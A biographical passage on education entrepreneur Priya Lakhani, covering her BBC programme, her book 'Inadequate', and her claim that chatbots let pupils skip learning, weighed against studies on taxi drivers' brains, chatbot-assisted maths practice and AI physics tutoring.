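### The BBC and *Inadequate*

Lakhani was already commenting for the BBC when she began planning CENTURY Tech. Since 2023 she has co-hosted *AI Decoded*, a BBC News programme that explains developments in AI to a general audience. CST members may speak to the media in a personal capacity, but they should make that clear at the start of an interview and may not discuss confidential advice.

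In her book, *Inadequate: The system failing our teachers and your children*, Lakhani argues that the fault lies with how the education system works, and that teachers suffer from it as well as pupils. This matches what she said about the school visits that led to CENTURY Tech.

### Chatbots and the effort of learning

In a TED talk released as a podcast in December 2025, Lakhani argued that pupils were using chatbots to avoid learning. In her view, knowledge lasts when people work for it, so well-designed AI should make pupils produce answers instead of giving them the answers.

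She supported the point about effort with research on London taxi drivers, who must memorise thousands of streets to get a licence. In the most informative of these studies, *Acquiring "the Knowledge" of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes* (2011), Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire scanned 79 trainees at the start of their training and many of them again three to four years later. Those who had qualified had gained grey matter in the back of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Those who had failed or dropped out had not, and neither had people who never trained.

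The study is good evidence that years of demanding learning can change an adult brain. It is much weaker evidence about homework, because it did not compare hard ways of learning with easy ones and nobody in it used AI.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports a more direct test. Nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the hint-giving version raised them by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised with only books and notes, while those who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as the books-and-notes group.

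This strongly supports Lakhani's warning, since students did better with the chatbot but learned less. It only partly supports her remedy, because the better design prevented the harm but improved students' results only in practice, not in the exam.

Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). They gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with a carefully designed AI tutor and another in a class built around problem-solving. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. But they took the test straight after each lesson, so the study cannot show whether the learning lasted, which is central to Lakhani's argument. Harvard students may also be better at using a tutor than most schoolchildren.

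The two experiments are good evidence that design matters, but they are not evidence for CENTURY, because neither tested it. Lakhani's argument favours the kind of product she sells, since CENTURY requires pupils to answer questions. That is a reason to check her argument against independent research, which supports her warning about ordinary chatbots well. The benefits of better-designed ones are less certain.

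Lakhani also advises people to ask where an AI system's data come from and what biases they create. Schools could ask the same about CENTURY, which learned from pupils at the schools and colleges that used it. Its recommendations may therefore suit other pupils less well.
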